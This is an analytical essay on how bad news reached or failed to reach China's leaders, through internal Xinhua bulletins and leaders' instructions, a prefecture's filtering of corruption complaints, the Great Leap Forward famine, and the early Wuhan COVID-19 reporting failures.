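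A complete run of *Neibu cankao* from its first 15 years (September 1949 to December 1964) survives in Hong Kong, and Dimitrov coded all 3,612 issues. They reported famine, shortages, corruption, waste and unrest among ethnic and religious minorities, but the most frequent subject was hostile opinion about the party and its policies. In the same years *People's Daily*, the party's public newspaper, concentrated on achievements. Much bad news reached the bulletin, but the coding does not show how much the reporters left out.

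Mao Zedong and his premier, Zhou Enlai, insisted on reading internal bulletins right before going to bed, and in 1966 vice-premier Chen Yi called one of them "our daily bread". In 1953 Mao praised *Neibu cankao* for exposing officials who abused their power in the countryside.

In 1959, however, Mao complained to provincial party secretaries that the bulletin's reports of unrest at Beijing University in 1957 had been exaggerated and had frightened him. He suggested that they had contributed to the decision to launch the Anti-Rightist Campaign, a purge of the party's critics. This was a convenient excuse for Mao, but he may have been right that the reports were exaggerated, because journalists who know that leaders fear unrest have a reason to find it.

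Xinhua carried many favorable reports on "responsibility systems", rural experiments that Mao opposed, until he banned such reports in 1962. Schoenhals, who admits that the evidence is thin, thinks Mao feared that the reports would win over his colleagues. If so, Mao understood that a closed bulletin could inform other leaders as well as himself, and he preferred that they not know a policy he disliked was working.

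### What a leader's instruction does

A Chinese internal report starts with material from a reporter or scholar. Editors decide whether the material is fit for the public or should go into an internal series. A leader who receives the report can ignore it, read it, or also write a *pishi* on it, an instruction that the officials below must carry out. Wen-Hsuan Tsai's *The CCP's Neican/Pishi Model* (2015) treats this as a distinct way of making policy. Dimitrov cites it for the rule that a report with a *pishi* automatically becomes a policy document.

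Because a *pishi* leaves a record that a leader took notice, it is useful for studying the last steps of the warning chain. Dimitrov calculated from Xinhua's yearbooks that central leaders wrote instructions on 1,460 of the agency's internal reports in 2005 and on 4,557 in 2011, a rise from about four a day to more than twelve. He argues that this refutes the cliché that communist leaders ignore their intelligence.

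It refutes the strongest version of the cliché. But the figures do not include the number of reports Xinhua submitted, so they cannot be used to calculate what share the leaders ignored. They also do not distinguish warnings from welcome proposals, or orders to fix a problem from orders to keep it quiet.

A *pishi* can also help the person who wrote the report. Chinese academics told Dimitrov that internal reports can earn them larger bonuses and faster promotion than articles in open journals. A scholar who hopes to get a leader's attention will consider what that leader might like to read.

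### The scientists' letter of March 1986

*Neican* now come from many kinds of authors. Wang's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* lists government research offices, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, universities, ministries and state banks among the institutions that produce them. Well-connected researchers can also write to leaders directly. Wang Shaoguang, a political scientist, describes six proposals that changed national policy, the best known of which led to a large technology program.

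On March 3, 1986, four members of the Academy of Sciences wrote to the Central Committee. They were the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, the optics specialist Wang Daheng, the satellite-tracking engineer Chen Fangyun and the automation expert Yang Jiachi. Between them they had worked on China's first atomic bomb and its first satellite. They proposed that China keep up with strategic technologies abroad and develop its own high-tech sector faster.

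The letter reached Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, who wrote on it that the matter needed a swift decision. Over the next six months, the Central Committee and the government had more than 200 experts turn the proposal into a detailed plan. The leadership approved the plan after three rounds of scientific and technical assessment. It became the National High-Tech R&D Program, known as the 863 Program after the year and month of the letter.

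The *pishi* worked well here because it brought in 200 people who could judge the science, so Deng did not have to judge it himself. A leader warned about a reactor could use the same procedure.

But the four scientists were proposing a program, so they accused nobody of a mistake. No minister would lose a post if they were right, and many institutes stood to gain money. They were also too eminent for a junior official to stop. An unknown engineer reporting that a favorite project was unsafe would have had none of these advantages.

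Most of Wang's other cases are also proposals. In February 1984, 32 scientists asked for an Antarctic research station, and China opened one a year later on a reduced budget. Other authors promoted a bankruptcy law, price reform and more open trade on the coast. The closest to a critical report came from the economist Hu Angang, who argued in 1994 that the special economic zones should lose their privileges. The party committee in Shenzhen, the best known of these zones, repeatedly attacked him, but central leaders accepted most of his proposals. Criticism of a powerful city could therefore succeed, at least when central leaders had their own reasons to want the change. Wang, who co-wrote one of the reports, chose these cases because the reports had influence, so they don't show how often reports fail.

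### What one prefecture left out

Researchers need both a report and the material behind it to see what officials left out. In December 2014, someone leaked the emails of the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, which *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) identifies only as J. Prefecture.

The department monitored the internet for complaints and summarized them in regular reports. It kept some reports within the prefecture and sent others to the provincial government, so Pan and Chen could compare what the department knew with what it passed on. They found 2,768 emails from 2012 to 2014, of which 643 contained monitoring reports. They focused on January to November 2014, when the archive was fullest. After removing exact duplicates, they had 1,412 complaints, of which the department had sent 590 (42%) to the province.

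About 28% of the complaints accused officials of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, violence or illegal land seizures. Pan and Chen grouped these by who was accused. They also used the biographies of the prefecture's 14 top leaders to identify six counties where at least two of those leaders had been born or worked.

| Accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
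| The prefecture itself | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

The paper's text gives the first share as 31%, and Stanford News' *Stanford study offers a glimpse into shortcomings in China's anti-corruption drive* (2018) repeats that figure for all complaints of wrongdoing. But the paper's counts, 17 out of 78, come to 22%.

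The prefecture mainly protected its own leaders and the places they were connected to. It sent up to the province roughly 43% of the complaints that did not involve wrongdoing, such as those about smells and bad roads, and half of the accusations against counties where its leaders had no ties. The province therefore still received plenty of bad news, which may have made the reports look honest.

This pattern could reflect a preference for important or reliable complaints, so Pan and Chen controlled for factors including how common the topic was, how many people it affected and whether the writer had personal experience of it. The department was still 21 percentage points less likely to pass on complaints against the prefecture than other complaints. Among complaints about counties, it was 11 points less likely to pass on those against connected counties than the rest. Tone mattered more than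 either, with the department 51 points more likely to pass on the most positively worded complaints than the most negative.

The prefecture's party leaders decide whether the head of its propaganda department is promoted, so the department answers to the people it monitors. Leaving complaints out of a summary is also fairly safe, because every summary requires choices about what to include, and these are easier to defend than a false figure, which can be disproved. Most of the missing complaints were still on public websites that the prefecture could not censor. Provincial officials could have found them, but at that time provinces relied mainly on reports from the level below. Jennifer Pan told Stanford News that a person still writes the report, however good computers become at mining data.

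The study covers one prefecture and one email account. The province may have learned about the missing cases by telephone, from the police or from the offices that receive petitions. Pan and Chen reply that such channels would have made concealment riskier, so the department's decision to try it anyway is significant. Their reply is better evidence that the department was hiding cases than that the province was deceived. The prefecture does not seem unusual, since 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures had leaders in the same career position relative to their provincial superiors.

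Xinhua's reporters are better placed because their promotions do not depend on the prefecture. Local officials have to find other ways to influence them. In Shanxi, a coal-mining province, officials gave reporters cash and gold ingots to cover up an accident that killed 38 people, according to Kang's *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship* (Associated Press, 2022).

### Fear and frankness under Xi Jinping

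Kang focuses on fear, drawing on interviews with a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists, who said that Xi Jinping's concentration of power had made it risky to question the party line even in a confidential report. One Xinhua reporter's internal reports had helped bring down a senior executive at a state company, but an associate of the reporter said that the agency no longer had the power to protect him and that he could not publish such disclosures.

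The clearest example concerns the war in Ukraine. A Chinese expert wrote an internal report suggesting that the foreign minister call his Ukrainian counterpart, and the call took place about a week later. A colleague then urged the expert to recommend that Xi call Ukraine's president. The expert replied, "If I do that, I won't be able to write another report again". Another adviser, Hu Wei, argued in an online essay that China should side with Europe over the war. The essay drew more than 100,000 views before censors blocked it. A fellow at the Carnegie Endowment said that Hu published it because he doubted that his bosses would approve an internal report. If Hu thought he had a better chance of reaching the leadership through the censored internet, the internal channel was working poorly.

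Kang also writes that internal reports now rely heavily on social media, which censors have already filtered. When the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, the Xinhua reporter Liao Jun alerted Beijing in a confidential report, but wrote in her public stories that the disease did not spread between people. She also reported the arrest of eight "rumormongers", who were in fact doctors warning one another. That story discouraged others from speaking up, including possible sources for her own confidential reports.

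Dimitrov reached a more favorable conclusion in January 2025, arguing that internal publications still bring leaders negative information and tell them about popular dissatisfaction. He cites the growing number of *pishi*, a leaked 2011 directive that requires objective internal reports, and bulletins that leaked from a prefecture in 2014. One weekly bulletin covered 159 items from print media, 908 from online media and 509 from discussion forums, all about a single prefecture. The system scores each item as positive, neutral or negative and marks the negative ones for attention. A South China Morning Post column, *How China's leaders stay in touch with reality* (2021), likewise describes *neican* as a source of unvarnished truths.

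Neither side has very strong evidence about the present. Kang's sources are few, mostly anonymous and sometimes secondhand, and people whose reports are ignored may be more willing to talk to a foreign agency. Dimitrov's *pishi* counts are from before Xi took power, although he says attention to the reports has grown since. The latest bulletins he cites are from October 2014, when Xi had been party leader for less than two years. His conversations with Chinese academics in 2023 and 2024 support the claim that internal reports still matter to careers, but that incentive can encourage flattery as well as frankness.

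The two accounts also concern different kinds of bad news. Dimitrov's bulletins report that the public is unhappy or that a local office has failed, while Kang's sources were afraid to say that Xi himself had made a mistake. A system could easily get better at reporting public discontent and local failures while getting worse at reporting the leader's own mistakes, and this seems the most likely reading of the evidence so far. That would seriously weaken its ability to detect danger in a project the top leader had personally backed.

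In July 2024 *Beijing News* reported that tanker trucks were carrying fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between. Dimitrov strongly suspects that internal reports had described the practice months or even years earlier, and he proposes checking the dates on those reports when they become available. This is an easy test, because no leader had staked a reputation on tanker trucks. The bulletins on the zero-COVID policy, which Xi had championed, would be a harder one. Kang's sources were too pessimistic if those bulletins plainly described the policy's failures before the protests of November 2022, but right if the criticism began only after the government had dropped the policy.

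## How warnings failed in China's Great Leap Forward famine

Mao Zedong had access to production figures and secret bulletins in 1958, when people in the countryside began to starve. Over the next three years China went through the worst man-made famine in recorded history, and the government kept exporting grain through the two deadliest years. Historians still disagree about whether local officials deceived Mao or he knew enough to stop the famine but continued his policies.

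### Counting the dead

Serious estimates of the famine's death toll range from 17 million to 45 million. Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, traces several of them to their sources. The lowest comes from Jiang Zhenghua, an engineer turned demographer. Demographers who used the censuses and death rates that China released in the early 1980s estimated 27 to 30 million. Yang Jisheng, a Xinhua journalist who searched provincial archives while pretending to study grain production, estimated 36 million. The historian Frank Dikötter estimated 45 million.

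Estimates of the famine's death toll differ mainly because the records are poor. Officials failed to record over a third of all deaths between the censuses of 1953 and 1964, so anyone who relies on recorded deaths, as Jiang mainly did, gets a low total. Demographers must also estimate how many people would have died without the famine. Ó Gráda, in *Great Leap into Famine*, objects that Dikötter's normal rate of 10 deaths per thousand people is implausibly low. China had roughly 650 million people, so raising that rate by one per thousand lowers the famine's toll by about 650,000 deaths a year.

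Sun Jingxian, a Chinese mathematician, claimed in 2013 that fewer than 2.5 million people had died in the famine, and that most of the missing had only moved and dropped off the registers. Garnaut replies that Sun ignored the censuses and fertility surveys. Even a writer who sides with Sun noticed that the 1964 census counted fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census, which is hard to explain without mass death among the old. The demographers' estimate of 27 to 30 million deaths seems safest because it rests on censuses as well as death records.

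### The yield race of 1958

In November 1957 Mao announced that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. In the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that followed, officials herded peasants into huge communes and about 41 million people left farming. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao first silenced doubters. He made the premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun confess to excessive caution. He promoted enthusiasts, and some provincial leaders who hesitated lost their posts.

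Local officials then competed to report implausibly high yields. On June 8, 1958, a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tons per hectare. By late September, Qinghai had claimed more than four times as much. Guangdong made the highest claim for rice, equal to about 450 tons per hectare.

All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures exaggerated their 1958 grain harvest. Jilin exaggerated the least, by 13.4%. Sichuan reported twice what it had harvested. Shandong overstated its harvest by 307.8%, claiming 50 million tons when it had harvested about 12 million.

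Leaders in Beijing knew that the harvest figures were somewhat inflated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, marked them down and told Mao to expect 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The real harvest was about 200 million tons, just over half of Tan's worst case.

The exaggerated figures left peasants with less food because the state based its demands on the expected harvest. Suppose a village grows 100 tons of grain, its leaders claim 200, and the state takes 30%. The village hands over 60 tons and keeps 40, when accurate figures would have left it 70. Mao also concluded from the imaginary surplus that China could plant less grain, and the sown area fell by about 10% in 1959.

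The national statistics bureau could not check any of this, because it had no field offices of its own. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them.

Leaders also toured the countryside, but local officials usually staged what the leaders saw. Leaders used some visits for publicity. ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever* describes Mao briefly doing manual labor for the cameras at a reservoir near Beijing. Planners had put the reservoir in the wrong place, and it dried up within a few years. According to an official report, 235 dams and reservoirs collapsed in 1960 because of bad construction.

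### What Beijing heard before July 1959

Some bad news did reach the capital. On April 25, 1958, the Central Committee's General Office distributed a summary of telephone reports describing acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui, 1.3 million people had no food supplies, and in Gansu people were eating bark and roots. The summary blamed local officials for not uncovering the problem, rather than the political campaign that had pushed them to collect too much grain. It is included in a collection of archive documents reviewed in Bernstein (2013), *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*.

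Mao paid attention to the warnings for a while. In October 1958 he expressed concern about 40,000 people who had starved in Yunnan. Late that autumn he condemned officials who worked peasants to exhaustion without enough food, as Bernstein recounts in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006). He recognized that a main cause was the pressure on officials to prove they were not "rightists", the party's label for people who resisted its radical policies. In the spring of 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation.

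At this stage the warnings were reaching Mao, at least in part, and he believed them. He demanded that officials correct the abuses but would not give up the campaign that caused them.

### Peng Dehuai's letter

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in the south. The defense minister, Peng Dehuai, was one of the few people senior enough to warn Mao directly. He wrote Mao a long letter criticizing the Leap's radicalism and the false harvest reports, and Mao purged him. Fan and colleagues point out that the letter did not mention famine.

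Mao then revived the Leap and launched a harsh new campaign against rightists. The party labeled 3.65 million officials as rightists, and acknowledged in May 1961 that 70% had not deserved it. An official who reported a shortage after Lushan risked being accused of the same offense as Peng. The harvest fell by 15% in 1959, yet the state took 39.7% of the grain crop in the following collection season, a higher share than ever before.

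Ordinary people still tried to warn Beijing. The documents Bernstein reviews include six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao or to party committees. In one Guizhou county, the party secretary ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. One of them, from a propaganda official to Mao, described exaggerated output and mass starvation. The authorities publicly humiliated its author and sent him to hard labor. In Shizhu County, Sichuan, some villagers walked to other counties to mail their letters. Investigators later judged the letters from Shizhu "fairly accurate".

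### A million deaths in Xinyang

Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, usually had good harvests. *Incredible courage* (McGregor, 2020) draws on the memories of Yu Dehong, secretary to Xinyang's mayor. In 1959 officials from the prefecture's 18 counties met to report their harvests and, after a furious argument, settled on a total three or four times the real harvest. In early 1960 Yu walked past thousands of corpses beside the roads and in the fields.

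About a million people starved there between October 1959 and April 1960. The local government had taken their food and forcibly prevented them from leaving, according to O'Neill's *The politics of death*. The blockade stopped them from finding food elsewhere and from telling anyone outside what was happening.

A Xinhua reporter stationed in Xinyang saw one corpse after another from the window of a long-distance bus. He was unusually well placed to raise the alarm, because Xinhua's reporters could send confidential reports to Beijing that local officials could not block. He told Yang Jisheng that he had watched people who spoke the truth come to ruin, and asked, "how could I dare to write an internal reference report?" Facts and Details' *Xinyang Incident* reproduces the interview.

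Mao learned of the disaster in Xinyang on October 24, 1960, about a year after the mass deaths began. The report he received put deaths from hunger and violence at 1.05 million, and Bernstein writes that it deeply shocked him. Other places had suffered as badly. In 1993 a former official named Lu dictated a defense of his conduct, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Xinyang was not only place*. He rejected the term "Xinyang incident" because mass starvation had occurred in many places that spring. Lu had an obvious interest in saying so, but the death rates support his claim. In 1960 the rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui and 54 in Sichuan, compared with a national rate of 10.8 in 1957.

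### The investigations of 1960–61

After the Xinyang report, Mao sent his colleagues to investigate regions across the country. He also asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, apparently because he did not trust his colleagues to tell him the truth.

Liu Shaoqi, China's president and second-ranking leader, spent two months in early 1961 in his home area in Hunan. A stay that long in a place he knew was much harder for local officials to stage than a short tour. Hu Jiwei, then an editor of *People's Daily*, recalls assisting him there in his *Foreword* to a database of famine documents. Liu told journalists that having newspapers during the Leap had been more damaging than having none.

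Policy changed quickly after that. Beijing cut its grain demands, sent millions of migrants back to their villages and raised grain imports from 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.81 million in 1961. Fan and colleagues, whose estimates are at the low end, count 10.12 million deaths in 1960 and 2.12 million in 1961. Yet villages kept less grain per person in 1961 than in any of the three previous years. Relief probably explains much of the fall in deaths, but by then many of the weakest were already dead. A demographer who visited Fengyang, in Anhui, in 1962 told McGregor that the oldest person left there was 43 and the youngest seven.

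About two thirds of the documents in the collection Bernstein reviews date from 1961 and 1962 and come from investigations that Beijing ordered. Once they had those orders, officials were able to find out what had happened in their own counties. But they mostly investigated the levels below them, and their reports do not explain the part that radical provincial leaders played.

### Inferring knowledge from grain shipments

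No record shows directly what each level of government knew in 1959, so Fan and colleagues inferred it from what each level did with its grain. The state had been the only legal buyer of grain since 1953. Beijing decided how much each province sent to other provinces or abroad, and from 1958 the provinces decided how much of the rest to sell back to villages that were short of food. They reasoned that if Beijing knew about the famine, it would have taken less from the provinces that were suffering most, and that provincial leaders would have sold more back if they knew.

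They used provincial data for 1954 to 1966 and measured each flow of grain against its average for 1955–57. For province *i* in year *t*, their equation is roughly

*flow*(*i*, *t*) = *β*(*t*) × *famine*(*i*, *t*) + controls + error.

The number *β*(*t*) measures how strongly the flow responded to the famine's severity in a given year. The controls include population, urbanization, rainfall, the amount of grain the state collected and lasting differences between provinces. One measure of severity is how far a province's harvest fell below its earlier average. With that measure, *β* gives the change in each flow for every 100 tons of lost harvest:

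| Year | Grain Beijing moved out | Grain the province sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 tons | +22 tons |
| 1956 | −29 tons | +26 tons |
| 1959 | +4 tons | +15 tons |
| 1960 | −4 tons | +11 tons |
| 1961 | −12 tons | +5 tons |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests, Beijing took much less grain from the provinces that had lost the most. In 1959 and 1960, its response to harvest losses was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Beijing began to respond again only in 1961, while the provinces responded throughout the period.

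Fan and colleagues repeated the test with three other measures of severity: excess deaths, births, and child deaths reported in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women. The results for the provinces in 1959 and 1960 were similar, and again Beijing gave no relief before 1961. In 1959 it even took more grain from the provinces with the most deaths.

China also kept exporting grain during the famine. Net exports reached 4.16 million tons in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s, and stayed above 2.6 million in 1960. The granaries still held 16.5 million tons that year. Local officials ran those granaries and often drew on them without telling Beijing, so they were feeding some people while denying that those people were hungry.

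The study is convincing about the provinces, because officials would hardly have sold extra grain to villages without knowing that the villages were short of it. It is less convincing about Beijing, since leaders who knew about the famine and pressed on would have produced the same zeros as leaders who knew nothing. Fan and colleagues answer that Mao could not have accepted millions of deaths, because peasants were the party's base and famines had brought down dynasties. That is a reasonable argument about his motives, but the grain data cannot test it.

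### Beijing's other sources

Fan and colleagues also write that Beijing had no other channel for systematically checking what the provinces reported. Newspapers printed only triumphs, and the state had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage. Their claim covers only systematic checks, since Beijing did have other sources.

Song Yongyi writes in the preface to a database that Xinhua's bulletin *Neibu cankao* and other classified papers recorded dozens of cases of large-scale famine deaths between about 1955 and 1958. In one case, in the Luliang area of Yunnan, as many as 20,000 people starved. The police also updated their household registers twice a year with figures from each county, but very few people could see them. A few local governments reported grain shortages to Beijing in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and several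 months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had grown worse.

The leadership therefore had enough information to justify an investigation, though probably not enough to know how much grain each province needed. It is harder to tell whether *Neibu cankao* kept reporting starvation after Lushan. The reporter in Xinyang did not, but one man's recollection is not enough to establish what the whole agency did. Historians could check by counting the bulletin's monthly reports of starvation before and after July 1959.

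Bernstein argues in a 2006 article that Mao should have known, without new reports, that reviving the Leap would do peasants at least as much harm as before. Mao had learned of that harm in the winter of 1958–59 but "wilfully ignored" the lesson. In the spring of 1960 he again expressed concern about abnormal deaths but did not apply the pressure needed to stop them. Dikötter goes further in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010), arguing that Mao received many reports of the famine and pressed for more grain anyway.

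### "Let half the people die"

The most disputed evidence is a remark Mao made at a party meeting in Shanghai on March 25, 1959. He said that when there was not enough to eat, it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. In *A calamity made by man*, O'Neill calls the remark irrefutable proof that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it.

Dikötter obtained the record from the Gansu provincial archives. The Wilson Center's *Mao Zedong's Remarks at the March 25, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai* describes it as covering both agriculture and industry, and the dispute is over which of these Mao's remark was about. In an earlier article, Garnaut quoted the sentences just before the remark, in which Mao says that China must cut its major projects from 1,078 to 500 and that spreading resources evenly would sabotage the Leap. On this reading, the "people" who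 should die are industrial projects. Dikötter replied that he had never heard of such a metaphor and that it would be a strange choice during mass starvation. Bernstein instead reads the remark as hyperbole of the kind Mao also used about nuclear war.

The famous remark best fits the surrounding sentences if it is read as being about projects. That reading does not clear Mao, because at the same meeting he told officials that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain, and that statement was certainly about food. His worry soon afterwards about 25.2 million hungry people is also better evidence of what he knew than the famous remark.

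The remark may still have done harm. Shortly after the meeting, a poster appeared in Shandong saying that Mao had ordered half the population to starve. Bernstein thinks such words may have encouraged officials to collect grain no matter how many people died.

### Which steps failed

Villagers and local officials everywhere noticed the famine, so the first step of the warning chain worked. In the winter of 1958–59, the next three steps worked well enough for Mao to understand that people were starving because of how officials were carrying out the Leap. The first serious failure was at the last step, action, because he tried to curb the abuses but kept the policy.

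At Lushan, Mao treated an accurate warning as an attack instead of believing it. His punishment of Peng and the campaign that followed destroyed much of the reporting from lower officials. By 1960 leaders in Beijing were probably as badly informed as Fan and colleagues say, but largely because of what Mao had done in July 1959, so their account is easier to reconcile with Bernstein's than it first appears.

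Local officials, as well as Mao, affected the death toll, because they could soften Beijing's demands or enforce them brutally. Shaanxi had the same national leadership as Sichuan, yet its death rate in 1960 was 12.3 per thousand, less than a quarter of Sichuan's. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, used county data to dispute the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the central leadership, though he agrees that their zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths. Provincial officials who quietly fed their own villages, however, did not correct the figures Mao received, and Beijing kept demanding grain while those figures stood.

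## Direct electronic reporting of disease and pollution in China

Local officials could falsify harvest figures during the famine because they relayed the figures to Beijing. Since 2003 the Chinese government has tried to collect some kinds of data without going through local officials. Hospitals report infectious diseases over the internet, and air monitors send readings to Beijing every hour. The monitors greatly reduced the falsification of pollution figures. The hospital network was built to detect emergencies like the one in Wuhan in December 2019, but it failed there.

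### The hospital network

Until the 1980s, counties mailed in their case numbers once a month. The numbers took 30 to 40 days to reach the Ministry of Health, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers later sped this up, but the data still went through every level of government. When SARS, a deadly pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in late 2002, local governments had no legal duty to report it. *Beyond pilotitis* explains that doctors were diagnosing it as atypical pneumonia, which was not on the list of reportable diseases.

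In 2004 the government launched an online disease-reporting network, which cost 730 million yuan, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* (Vlieg, Fanoy and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. A doctor who diagnoses one of 39 listed diseases enters the case on a standard online form, within two hours for the most dangerous diseases and 24 hours for the rest. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing and the local disease control centers can see the report. If cases pass a set threshold, software sends a text message to the county's specialists, who investigate and enter their findings.

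A new disease cannot be on the list, so health officials added a category for pneumonia of unknown cause. It covers patients with a fever, pneumonia on an X-ray, a normal or low white-cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. A single report triggers a text message. More than five in one area should bring CDC investigators, according to Liu (2021) in *For Whom the Warning System Tolls*.

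The network helped China detect several kinds of bird flu. In March 2019 Gao Fu, the director of China CDC, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again.

But doctors rarely used the category for unexplained pneumonia. They had to persuade a supervisor, then a director, then a committee of experts before a case could go into the network. During a bird flu outbreak in 2013, health authorities let doctors skip the committee. The authorities received 1,118 reports in five weeks, more than in the previous ten years, and soon restored the old procedure because laboratories and investigators could not keep up.

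Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, checked how well the reporting category for unexplained pneumonia was working at two large hospitals in Anhui province. For three months in 2016, staff searched the records of 2,619 patients admitted with respiratory infections. Of these, 335 met the definition of unexplained pneumonia, and the hospitals had reported none of them. In 76% of the interviews about these cases, the doctor had not known the reporting system existed. One case reached the local disease control center, but nobody entered it in the national system after it tested negative for influenza.

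Two hospitals cannot represent the whole country, but the result contrasts sharply with earlier evaluations, which found that hospitals failed to report only 4 to 23% of cases of listed diseases. Feng Zijian, a senior official at China CDC, co-wrote the study, so the agency had good reason to know about the weakness when the paper appeared in September 2019.

### Wuhan in December

Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reconstructed the outbreak in his 2024 book *Wuhan*. He told Peaple that he was struck by how much information officials already had at the end of December (*Dali Yang*, 2024).

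Doctors were the first to notice the outbreak. On December 16 Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a patient with a high fever that medicine did not bring down. On December 29 Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another hospital, reported seven cases to health officials. Three of the patients were from one family and had not been to the Huanan seafood market, where most of the early patients worked or shopped. By December 30 the city's disease control offices had counted 25 cases. Yang said in a *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that local health officials had chosen not to use the national network.

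Also on December 30, Ai received a laboratory report that wrongly identified a patient's infection as SARS. Caixin's *Wuhan Doctors Say Colleagues Died in Vain Amid Hospital Official Cover-Up* (2020) attributes the error to a limited genetic database or a failure to retest. Ai told her hospital's infection-control department and sent the report to other doctors. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the hospital, was among those who passed on the warning that evening. The false result probably alarmed people more than an accurate report of an unknown virus would have, because Chinese doctors knew what SARS was.

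Two urgent notices from Wuhan's health commission, ordering hospitals to send it details of the strange pneumonia, leaked online the same day. Gao Fu saw them in group chats that evening, according to Yang's article *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (Good Authority, 2020). He telephoned the head of Wuhan's disease control center, learned that the city was well past the reporting threshold, and alerted the National Health Commission, the ministry above China CDC. Officials in Hubei, Wuhan's province, maintain that they reported the cases promptly.

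A national team reached Wuhan on December 31, and the city announced 27 cases. China CDC later found that there had been 104 cases in December, 15 of them fatal.

### Wuhan in January

Wuhan closed the market on January 1. The next day, national television reported on the eight "rumormongers". On January 3, police made Li sign a reprimand. Some of the first cases finally entered the network that day, but local officials were starting to keep new ones out.

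Leaked documents from Central Hospital describe how officials restricted its reporting. On January 3 an official from a district disease control center told the hospital to report cases only when superiors said so. On January 12 an inspector named Xu said that doctors could file reports only after city and provincial experts had been consulted. The next day Wang Wenyong, who ran infectious disease control in Jianghan district, asked the hospital to change reports it had filed on January 10 so that they named other illnesses. The hospital asked the district to collect samples and waited three days. National rules allowed 12 hours for an expert consultation, after which the hospital was supposed to report any case it still could not explain. By the time anyone came for samples, the hospital had 48 suspected cases.

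These instructions came partly from disease control officials because, as Yang told Peaple, their offices answer to the local health commission, not to China CDC. Hubei and Wuhan were also holding their annual political meetings, when officials especially dislike bad news.

Wuhan's health commission had also narrowed the definition of a case. From January 3 it counted only patients who had been to the market or had close contact with a patient who had. This excluded anyone infected further along a chain of transmission, so a virus spreading through the city would look like an outbreak confined to the market, which had already closed.

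Concealment was only one motive for the narrow definition. Yang says some leading experts wanted it because it was flu season and a broad definition would have meant testing too many people. The flood of reports in 2013 suggests that this was a real problem, but it was a poor reason not to test a sample of patients with no link to the market.

The national teams saw little that contradicted the local account. Xu Jianguo, who led the first team, told a Hong Kong newspaper on January 6 that there was no evidence of spread between people. A second team arrived on January 8. Local officials told one visiting epidemiologist that the illness was not much worse than seasonal flu and that hundreds of close contacts had stayed healthy. Later research showed that more than half a dozen doctors and nurses caught the virus before or during the team's stay. Liu cites a Chinese magazine's report that the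 local government took the lead and the experts could only assist it. According to one participant, Wuhan presented 41 confirmed cases and more than 100 suspected ones at a meeting on January 10. The experts asked the city to publish both figures, but it published only the confirmed cases.

China CDC registered no new cases from January 5 to January 17, according to internal bulletins obtained for the Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020). Wuhan officials may not bear all the blame. On January 12 the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed the virus in six members of a family in Shenzhen, far to the south, and he says he told disease control offices at every level, including Beijing. The bulletins did not include those cases. The Associated Press' *Toxic* later reported that health officials in Beijing had also closed the laboratory of a scientist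 who had sequenced the virus.

### What changed Beijing's mind

On January 13 Thailand reported the first case outside China. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, told provincial health officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. A memo of the meeting singles out the Thai case as a significant change and tells every region to prepare for a pandemic. Beijing then distributed test kits, loosened the criteria for confirming cases and ordered hospitals to look for patients.

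Wuhan added four cases to its count on January 17, another 17 on January 18 and 136 on January 19. The political meetings in Hubei were ending at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the rise Beijing's orders caused. The memo is better evidence than the rise in cases that the Thai case mattered, because it records what officials told each other in private.

The public heard none of this for six days. On January 15 China CDC internally began its highest level of emergency response, and the same day the head of its emergency center said on television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. Wuhan went ahead with a banquet for tens of thousands of people. The Associated Press estimated that more than 3,000 people caught the virus during that week. Ray Yip, a former head of the US CDC's office in China, thought the delay was not unreasonable given how much the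 government was doing in private. But people in Wuhan could have worn masks and stayed away from the banquet if they had known, and one study found that acting a week earlier could have cut infections by two-thirds.

The last push came from a new group of experts that included Yuen and Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS. Before going to Wuhan, Zhong asked doctors there whether hospital staff were falling ill, because he did not trust local officials to tell him. The group finished its assessment on January 19 and warned leaders in Beijing that the situation was grim. On January 20 Zhong told the country on television that the virus spread between people.

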